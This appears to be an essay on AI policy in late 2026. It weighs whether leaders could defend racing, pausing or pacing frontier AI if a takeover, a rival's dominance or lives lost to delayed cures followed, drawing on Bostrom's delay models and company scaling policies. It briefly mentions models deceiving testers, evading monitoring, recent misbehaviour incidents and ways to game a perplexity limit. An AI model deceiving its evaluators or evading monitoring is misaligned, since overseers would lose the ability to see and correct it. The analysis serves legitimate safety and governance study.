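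Bauschard argues more convincingly that if AI becomes powerful enough to make factories and alliances irrelevant, we shouldn't assume the United States would still control it. Brose's argument that a lost lead would be fatal depends on AI being overwhelmingly powerful, but the more powerful it is, the more dangerous it is to hurry. That doesn't refute him, because an AI could be both overwhelming and obedient. But she could fairly say that AI's power gave her reasons for both speed and caution.

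### The racer who loses anyway

Suppose the president raced and China dominated the world anyway. Her accusers can't say that she was too slow, but they can ask whether China relied on research that her race produced.

Chinese companies can learn from American ones without spying, through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Parrack lists distillation and theft among the reasons the American lead may be illusory, and adds that American companies are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign state. An essay in Lawfare argues that the leader's progress has often helped competitors catch up. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google.

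If China depends on American progress, slowing America also slows China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect this because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less worth stealing. *America First* reaches a similar conclusion from researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what went into Kimi K3, though it isn't clear how confident Leech would be in the figures. Chinese researchers also make their own advances, so China would slow less than America.

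So a president who raced must also justify hurrying to build a model that could decide who ruled the world when she knew her companies couldn't guard it. She could defend herself if she had paid for much better security as she went. Equally, a president who slowed down gets no credit for the extra time if the companies didn't use it to improve their security.

### Slowing down together

If both sides keep to a coordinated pause, neither concedes an advantage to the other, so critics instead accuse her of being naive to trust Beijing.

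In December 2026, a US president had few Chinese commitments on AI to rely on. In September, Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the Treasury Secretary's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither agreement limits the pace of development. A president who paused because of such promises would have no good answer for her accusers, so she would have needed a way to detect cheating.

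In the basic version of Dean and Larsen's method, each company logs every job it runs and the hours of chip time it takes, and independent auditors check the logs. They concede that this isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, a company with a 20% cap might use 26% without being caught. Its research would then go about 14% faster than it should (√(26 ÷ 20) ≈ 1.14), which most governments could probably accept.

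The auditors can only check data centres they know about. Suppose China hid a project with a tenth of the compute that a leading laboratory normally uses. If the square root still holds at that scale, the project would run at about a third of normal speed and take some nineteen months to make six months' progress. Inspectors who could find it within a year would leave it little time to gain a decisive lead. (A breakthrough that needed few chips would spoil this calculation.)

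A complete pause is simpler to verify than a slowdown, because nobody has to decide which research counts as improving capabilities. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to use all their compute for running existing models. But anyone who cheats gains more from a pause than from a slowdown, because everyone else has stopped.

With inspections of this kind, a coordinated pause is easier to defend than any other option if a rival later becomes dominant. If China won through a project that good inspectors had missed, a decision-maker who had chosen the pause could still say that she took the precautions a reasonable person would take.

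### The same question in Beijing

A Chinese leader has to imagine the opposite future, in which he slowed down and the United States won. In that future, Washington decides which chips China may buy and what becomes of Taiwan, and American AI systems can cut off Shanghai's electricity.

He was also warned. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said, AsiaOne reports, that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Anthropic had described two possible versions of 2028. In the one it hoped for, America had tightened its export controls and democracies set the rules for AI. It also thought safety talks with China were most likely to succeed in that version, though to somebody in Beijing it must look a lot like adversary dominance.

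Li Yong, a trade researcher, told Qi that American talk of slowing down was a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, said Americans always assume other countries "will do to them what they would do to others". Zhou's remark is fair, but it applies equally to any Chinese official who sees every American proposal as containment. Neither comment would help a Chinese leader if the danger of losing control turned out to be real.

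Xi has at least acknowledged that danger. At his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen in November, he called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The call didn't commit Xi to anything, but after a takeover he could hardly claim that he hadn't known of the risk.

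Slowing down would deprive China of its chance to catch up. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it in second place permanently, and that the United States must be prepared to use threats to get a mutual deal. They are probably right that China would refuse. If both countries slow down equally, the one behind stays behind, and a Chinese leader who agreed to that would find the decision hard to defend from this viewpoint. Threats might get him to sign, but they would also confirm his fears about American power.

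He might have more room than this suggests. JPMorganChase, in a report on the two countries' strategies, describes China as betting on rapid adoption, cheap models that are good enough, and exports to developing countries. A limit on frontier research would interfere less with that plan than with the American one, which relies on having the most capable models. He would presumably want assurance that China could get enough chips to carry out the plan.

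If fear of a rival excuses racing in Washington, it also excuses racing in Beijing, even though each government's speed adds to the other's fear. Another essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that America can't risk regulating AI because China won't. That judgment is fair for pacing that would preserve the American lead, but too strong for a long unilateral pause. Either leader would need to have made a serious offer to slow down together before using the other as an excuse.

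### The race against a German bomb

People have raced a feared rival before. In 1939, physicists in Britain and the United States had good reason to worry about a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had just discovered nuclear fission, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in Liverpool, hated the idea of such a weapon but thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using one. In early 1944 he went to Los Alamos to join the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb.

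Germany wasn't close to building a bomb. Its army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and its physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. In November 1944 the American intelligence mission Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing how little they had achieved. When Rotblat learnt late that year that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave, and he left on Christmas Eve. Nearly everyone else stayed, though the race had been against Germany, and in August 1945 the bombs destroyed two cities in Japan.

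Under the information constraint, the weakness of the German project doesn't count against the people who started the race. In 1942 they had good grounds for their fear and no easy way to test it. In 1943 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, helped set up Alsos to find out. But by the end of 1944 their original reason had gone, and anyone who knew that needed another reason to carry on. Some had one, because they believed the bomb would end the war with Japan and save lives. Rotblat recalled in a 1985 essay that the most common reason his colleagues gave him was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work, which would be a weak justification to offer someone in Hiroshima.

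A racer therefore has a duty to keep checking whether the rival is still close. The duty is stronger when racing is dangerous and checking is easy. To learn about the German atomic project, investigators had to follow an army across France. Today anyone can download the latest Chinese open-weight model and test it the same day, although learning about an unreleased one would require spying. An American racer in 2026 thus has less excuse for relying on last year's impression of China than Groves had for overestimating Germany.

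Her findings might support her. China is only months behind, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI race is imaginary. But if the gap grew to two years, her reason for hurrying would be much weaker. If she couldn't say how large a lead would let her slow down, one would have to wonder whether she was ever hurrying because of the rival.

The Manhattan Project also shows the risk of theft. The Americans were racing Germany, but their work helped to arm the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy.

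The president who slowed down had the same duty to check. If she capped research at her country's companies because China was six months behind, she needed to have the gap measured every few months, and to look for smuggled chips and a Chinese project pooling compute. She also couldn't assume she would act in time on what she learnt, so the law should have set in advance who would measure the gap and at what point the cap would rise. Then, much as the cook could defend the pasta, she could defend having slowed down if China won through a project nobody could have been expected to find.

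## Could a pause be defended if it cost lives?

Suppose the United States and China paused frontier development together in January 2027, the inspections worked, nobody cheated, and no rival got ahead. Years later they resumed and built an AI that cured most cancers and began to reverse ageing. Researchers then established that it would have been just as safe without the pause. A widower whose wife died shortly before the cure arrived asks why the leaders delayed it.

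Bostrom has worked out the complaint against a pause in the most detail. He starts from the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that cured everything a year sooner might have saved nearly all of them.

People who fear superintelligence sometimes compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is misleading because anyone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas everyone alive today is going to die anyway. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient, but without it he will probably die within months. The patient can also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

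### The simplest model

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it then gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it if

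(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The general version allows for other death rates and for changes in how good life is. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after, launching is better when

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

Making life twice as good after the launch raises the limit only from 97.1% to 98.6%. The length of life matters far more. If superintelligence added 20 years instead of 1,360, the limit would fall to 33%.

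Bostrom doesn't recommend taking a 97% risk. A reader pointed out in a comment on his paper that the same arithmetic would favour killing 97% of people to give the other 3% 1,400 years each. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable, since the model calculates only the effect on life expectancy. He added that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. That seems right, but it means a decision-maker can't defend a launch, or condemn a pause, by citing life expectancy alone.

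### How long to wait

Hardly anyone wants to choose between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at p₀ and declines at a continuous rate r, life expectancy is highest after a delay of

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or with no delay if the formula gives a negative number. Put simply, people should keep waiting as long as another year removes more danger from the launch than it adds in ordinary deaths.

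Suppose the risk of a failed launch is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting reduces it by two percentage points, to 18%. In the model, 2.5% of people die during that year, but a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so waiting adds deaths equal to about 2% of the population. The gain and the loss almost cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year reduces it by five points, and the best delay is more than nine years.

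Bostrom adds three complications. He discounts future years of life by 3% a year, which makes people less willing to risk their present lives for extra centuries in the distant future. He makes life after a successful launch twice as good, which favours launching sooner. He also assumes that an extra year is worth less to someone who already expects a very long life, which makes people more cautious. The table shows the best delay when the risk falls by a tenth each year, and each row adds to the assumptions in the row above.

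| Model | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With discounting | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With a better life after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With risk aversion | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The speed of safety research has a less obvious effect on the best delay. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, the best delay in the first version of the model is 3.9 years, because researchers soon finish most of the work. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best delay is zero, because waiting achieves so little. But this second result holds in only two of the model's four versions. The best delay is 29 years in the second version and 4.4 years in the fourth.

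The models also exaggerate how many people a short pause would kill. A death rate of one in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion, more than three times the real number. Bostrom gets this rate by spreading deaths evenly over time, but most people with 40 years left will die towards the end of those 40 years. With the real death rate of about 0.8% in his formula, the best delay for a 20% risk grows from eight months to about eleven years. (The correct figure is somewhat lower, since more of the people now alive will die each year as they age.)

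The launch may be a terrible gamble even after the best delay. In the risk-averse version, people who start with a 50% risk wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 20.6% chance of killing everyone. If the launch failed, the leader who ordered it would face much the same accusations as the racer.

### Hurrying first and pausing later

In a more elaborate model, Bostrom no longer assumes that safety research advances at a steady pace. Researchers can study only the predecessors of superintelligence until somebody can build it, so he expects a burst of progress once they have the real system. He supposes, for instance, that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years, and 2% from then on.

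If such a system were available today, the best pause before launching it would be 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for a risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80%. Each pause ends exactly when Bostrom assumed progress would slow down, so the results depend heavily on a guess about how research will go.

If people can also speed up the work that comes before the pause, doing so is often the best choice under the model. With superintelligence five years away and a risk of 20%, the best plan would be to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But if Amodei is right that researchers can already learn a great deal from today's AI systems, an earlier pause would be more useful than Bostrom assumes.

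Bostrom's last model is more helpful to someone who wants to pause. In it, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, but researchers can test it repeatedly, and a dangerous system is more likely to fail a test. Waiting for test results then works better than fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average delay from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, testing shortens the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years. Bostrom warns that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

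### Future generations and what people want

All these calculations count only people alive now. Bostrom is open about this, and told a critic that it isn't the view he would endorse all things considered. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that policymakers might still act on. This is harsh on someone who stated his limits so clearly, but Häggström has a point about the line on harbours, which reads like advice.

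Häggström cares about future generations, and even a little of that concern changes the results. Another commenter on Bostrom's paper assumed people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone who might live later. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay grew from eight months to eleven years. Those who waited could still expect to live about 1,000 years, so they would sacrifice little.

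Some philosophers doubt that people who never come to exist can have a complaint. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer defends the view that whether an act is permissible depends wholly on how it affects particular people. If you don't rescue a drowning stranger, the stranger has a complaint against your choice, but nobody has such a complaint if you don't create a happy person. Thornley similarly observes that declining to create someone leaves no existing person worse off.

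On this view, the widower's wife has a complaint against the leaders who paused. The eight billion people killed in a takeover would have a complaint against leaders who raced, but the future generations whom extinction prevented from being born would not. A decision-maker who also cares about those generations can still take them into account.

Häggström also thinks that Bostrom ignores what living people want. He expects that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, she would find the question absurd and wouldn't name even 1%. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the paper, made the related objection that a count of healthy years leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy and for the world not to end.

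Bostrom considers concern for relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, since a grandmother might accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want to hurry for hers. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so. Häggström is only guessing what they would say.

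### Longer lives without superintelligence

The widower assumes that only superintelligence could have saved his wife. Bostrom accepts that better medicine from another source could justify a much longer delay. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, launching superintelligence in 50 years might make sense, because most people alive today would live to benefit.

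He calculates how long the best pause would be if death rates fell as low without superintelligence as with it. If the system is already available and the risk is 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if the discount rate is also halved. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall in death rates is, and one commenter complained that this leaves out the factor that could overturn his conclusions.

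In his replies, Bostrom agreed that longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer delay worthwhile, but said progress had been slow. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. A pauser can halt frontier development and still let hospitals and drug companies use existing models. If she had paid for longevity research, she could tell the widower that she had tried to save his wife in another way. A program that only designs proteins is unlikely to take over the world, so if her pause had stopped medical AI too, she would have to explain why.

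### One year, ten years or no end

The pauser can't be blamed for not knowing that the AI was safe. In 2026 she had heard the same warnings as the racer, including Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. *The Problem* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024) reported that the institute's research scientists expected "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone developed such AI this decade.

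These warnings justify a pause only if she had reason to think waiting would make the AI safer. On a rough comparison, a year's pause would lead to at most 62 million deaths, or about 0.8% of the world's population. It would therefore save lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%. Amodei thought an extra year or two of research could reduce the danger greatly. If the leaders used the year for such research, f(one-year pause, lost benefits) seems close to zero.

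By the same calculation, a ten-year pause would allow up to 620 million deaths, so it would have to reduce the risk by nearly eight percentage points to make up for them. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, ten years would reduce it from 10% to 3.5%, which isn't quite enough, or from 50% to 17%, which is far more than enough. So somebody who had good reason to share Irving's estimate could defend a much longer pause than somebody who shared Hubinger's. The comparison ignores future generations, which makes pausing look worse than it may be, but it also assumes that AI would have prevented every death. Hansson wouldn't let this calculation decide the matter, but someone defending a pause can still use it as an argument.

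Over ten years she would also learn a lot. She can justify her 2026 decision by what she knew then, but if tests in 2030 strongly suggested the systems were safe, she would need a new reason to continue the pause into 2031. A ten-year pause with no reviews would commit her to ignoring whatever researchers discovered, and she could hardly justify that to the families of people who died in the ninth year.

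Doctors face a similar problem when they test a drug. In 1986, American researchers gave AZT, the first promising drug against AIDS, to about half of 282 patients and a placebo to the others. By September, 19 patients on the placebo had died and only one on AZT, so the researchers stopped the trial early and offered everyone the drug. They could defend having given those 19 people a placebo, because they hadn't known whether AZT would help. They couldn't have defended carrying on until Christmas. (The patients had at least agreed to take part, which the widower's wife had not.)

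A permanent pause is the hardest kind to defend to people who died waiting, who would eventually include everyone alive in 2026. In Bostrom's simplest model, such a pause is better for existing people only if superintelligence is almost certain to kill them. The pauser could reply that their children and grandchildren would live on, which is a good answer for anyone who cares about later generations. But she would also have to explain why no discovery, however reassuring, could have changed her mind.

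A conditional pause avoids this objection if the conditions are attainable and someone is working to meet them. Before pausing, the leaders should be able to describe a result that would persuade them to resume.

### Deaths without a culprit

When leaders decide to pause, they know that many people will die during the pause, but not which people. Hypothetical retrospection requires them to judge the decision as they would afterward, when the dead can be identified. If a one-year pause moves a cure from June 2035 to June 2036, the people who died of that disease in those twelve months have names, and their families know that the pause kept the cure from them. The leaders therefore can't dismiss these deaths as statistical, however tempting it is to care more about a particular patient in a hospital bed.

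She also shouldn't give them extra weight because she can picture them easily. A takeover that killed everyone would leave no widowers to accuse the racer, but the racer would have no less to answer for.

The pauser might also deny that she killed the widower's wife, since cancer did. This is a fairly good answer for a company that stops its own research. The company failed to save people, which is usually less bad than putting them in danger, although Pummer's drowning stranger shows that failing to save someone can still be wrong. A government that stops everyone else's research is more like a person who holds back a lifeguard. That might be right if the lifeguard were about to dive onto hidden rocks with a child on his shoulders, but it would still need a much better reason than not attempting a rescue oneself.

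The difference between failing to save people and imposing a risk on them still matters somewhat when a government imposes a pause, because a government that stops people from pursuing a dangerous project is protecting others. But some of the people it protects will die waiting for AI's benefits, and someone with a year to live might reasonably ask not to be protected.

### How a pause can backfire

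The pauser also has to answer for problems she could have foreseen. In February 2026, Bostrom listed ways that a pause, or even a campaign for one, might do harm. Governments might write rules that create paperwork without reducing the danger. They might exempt military projects, so that AI development moves from companies to armies. A pause could cause a recession and make countries more hostile to each other. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered.

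A commenter objected that many items on the list describe failed pauses and so are weak arguments against a successful one. That is true, but nobody can guarantee that a pause will succeed. A better objection to the list is that some of these failures are avoidable. The same commenter thought the warning about pausing too early might have applied in 2023 but probably didn't in 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face suggests this was right.

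Some precautions conflict with each other. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, companies may leap ahead when it ends, and Bostrom thinks this could be more dangerous than steady progress. (The leap would also make the delay to the cures shorter than the pause itself.) Governments can prevent the leap by restricting chips and research as well, as the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would. But that would require the kind of powerful control apparatus that Bostrom fears could make the world more totalitarian.

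The kind of pause he prefers needs no such apparatus. A developer that is ahead of its competitors uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, and has to resume when they catch up. With leads of only a few months, such a pause would allow much less time than many researchers want. A pause ordered by a government or agreed between countries could last longer, but would also be more likely to outlast the reasons for it.

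### Whether anyone would lift it

A strong reason to prefer a pause when the danger is uncertain is that leaders can lift it later, while extinction is permanent. This does not comfort the widower, because his wife's death is as final as any death in a takeover. Much of the harm from a pause remains after it is lifted, and the harm grows with every month that leaders take to change their minds.

The people in charge of a pause may also take too long to end it. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. When the date for launching superintelligence arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefits are still some way off, so another delay seems sensible. This could happen even if everyone was rational. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group may prefer to wait a few decades, and by then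 another group with the same preference will have replaced them.

Competition would normally end this, but a coordinated pause removes the competition. The leaders could reduce the danger by having the pause expire after a year unless they voted to renew it and published their reasons. They might then let it expire too soon, perhaps because one government was impatient. But if they renewed it, they could show the widower what they had known at each vote, and he could judge whether that justified making his wife wait another year.

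## Could continuing or pacing be defended in every future?

Racing would be hard to defend after an AI takeover. So would a president's decision to pause alone if China then won, or leaders' decision to delay a cure by ten years if a man's wife died waiting for it. A middle course needs a good reason too, even if it looks attractive at first under Hansson's fallback rule, which favours the option whose hardest future is least hard to defend. The clinic managers chose a middle course when they put sprinklers in only one ward, because the patients there couldn't leave their beds. Anyone who continues at the competitive pace, or somewhat slower, needs a reason as good as theirs.

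### The case for staying at the frontier

Amodei thinks the danger of AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something seems wrong. He therefore rejects the view, held by some people, that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, it matters a lot who builds AI, and a careful company may do more good at the frontier than by staying out.

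He also thinks a careful company improves its rivals, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) likes the recruiting story but thinks the overall bargain is bad. Anthropic's presence at the front encourages other companies to hurry towards superintelligence as well as to copy its precautions, and he considers even those precautions "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Amodei's argument therefore better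 justifies a place near the front than an effort to stay first.

The head of such a company might keep to the competitive pace, test her models more than most and publish what she learnt, and a takeover might still happen. If a rival's system took control, she can say the rival would have been even more careless without her example, but that defence hardly helps if the system was her own.

In both cases, survivors will remember that company heads had called the pace unsafe in September 2026. A ferry captain might tell a newspaper that the ferries on his route are dangerously overloaded, then load his own just as heavily because his competitors do. If it sinks, he can't say he misjudged the weight, only that his passengers would otherwise have boarded a worse ferry.

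That might be true, but he would still have to show that he did everything he could alone. An AI company can pause for a few weeks, give outsiders access, spend more on safety and lobby for strict laws without giving up its place in the race. Anthropic has done some of this, but it also circulated a draft bill that critics found weaker than the main one before Congress. It would have some difficulty justifying that bill to the survivors of a catastrophe.

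The date of the decision matters too. Early in 2026, Häggström attacked an essay in which Amodei insisted on pushing ahead and ended with "We have no time to lose." Anyone who decides to continue in December knows about the summer's incidents, which someone who agreed with the essay at the time did not.

### A promise to stop

A company could make continuing much easier to defend by promising to stop if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic made this promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to have stricter safeguards ready if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't provide them in time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

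In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) says that the policy had made it develop better safeguards, but that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

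Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models became dangerous enough, but they mostly hadn't. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. For example, Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Under the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

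These reasons are believable, and announcing the change was better than quietly missing a threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders still regard the change as a broken promise. Either way, it is evidence of how reliable such promises are. Hansson's decision-maker has to treat her own later choices as uncertain. Someone who defended continuing in 2024 because Anthropic would stop in time was relying on a commitment that lasted 29 months.

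Semafor reports that a board member wrote that the new policy was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Odyssey, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens, and when he begs them to let him go, they tie him tighter. The comparison is a better argument for the old policy than for the new one. However, the old policy had no equivalent of the crew, because nobody outside Anthropic could hold the company to its promise.

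Amodei says Anthropic would still stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. After a takeover, people would ask what evidence would have convinced it. The old thresholds, though flawed, were an attempt to specify that evidence. A careful company that continues is easier to defend than a racer, because it didn't set the pace and may have made its rivals safer. But without a stopping point that someone else can enforce, f(continuing, takeover) is still well above zero.

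### Amodei's three steps

Under Amodei's plan for pacing, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from governments where laws hinder this. Finally, the democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, without taking compliance on trust. The steps can overlap, and Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

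In November, Amodei turned much of this into an outline for legislation. The outline adds mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

He thinks anyone who proposes a slowdown has to say what people would do with the extra time, which is why he dismissed the 2023 pause. His own answer is to study the models that now misbehave. A more specific answer comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's research. Anthropic trains its models on tasks in thousands of environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. It could use the extra time to check these environments, which is slow, dull work that a company is likely to cut short when a rival is about to release a better model.

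Karpf thinks the first step will fail unless governments enforce it. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the law requires them. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He thinks that if they earn a fifth of what the engineers they work beside earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

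He is right that people a company can dismiss can't supervise it independently. But even weak evaluators would change what the company knew. If they report that a model is deceiving its testers and the company trains the next model anyway, the company's head can't claim after an AI takeover that nobody told her. This is a good reason to want evaluators even if they can't stop anything, since they might make the company's decision harder to defend.

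Critics also doubt that democracies can do enough among themselves. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to Amodei's earlier policy proposals, argues that if the risks are as large as he says, governance can't be limited to one coalition. The institute wants a UN process on verification and a central role in setting standards for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks. This would partly answer the Kenyan farmer, who has no vote in any of the countries Amodei has in mind. But it would probably be slower than an agreement among a few governments, and Amodei expects critical capabilities soon.

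### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) describes the two principles behind them in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company must show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

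In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would be risky and would require something like a global surveillance regime. Altman and Brockman later wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control. So after an AI takeover, OpenAI's leaders could no longer say that they had never thought of stopping as a real option.

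OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of N words and gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to p_N. (Real models predict pieces of words, but the idea is the same.) Its perplexity is then

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. So a limit would forbid companies from training models whose perplexity falls below a certain number.

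Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan found three drawbacks in using this measure as a limit. One is that it omits reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model but scores 137 for general capability against o3's 149. A limit based on this measure would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it is the weaker model.

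Kaplan also objects that companies could easily game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every word containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, although it may be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

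The remaining drawback is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. If so, a badly designed limit could make a takeover more likely.

Even a limit that worked as intended would only slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight models with equal perplexity and found that their capability rose about half as fast as that of the best open-weight models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies, a year's progress would take up to 23 months under a limit (12 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 23). Ivanov isn't sure it is, because companies would try harder to improve the rest of their training if that were the only way to progress.

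Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, as long as a reasonable third party enforces it, because the industry could improve a flawed standard later. Constantin points out that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes dismissed OpenAI's principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair to a day-old proposal, but a limit that companies may loosen whenever they judge themselves ready wouldn't restrain them much.

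The two companies disagree less than the argument about perplexity suggests. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Kaplan wants to track how well models evade monitoring, their capability after all training, and how much they speed up AI research. After a takeover, people would want to know whether anybody could still see what the system was doing and, if not, why the company continued. They would hardly care how well the system had predicted text.

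### Pacing in each future

Suppose the American government adopts something like Amodei's plan in 2027, companies develop AI at half speed, and a takeover happens in 2034. Survivors will say that the president knew of the danger and merely approached it more slowly. Some people already say this about pacing, and even Dean and Larsen, who designed a way to pace development, doubted that a year's delay would be enough.

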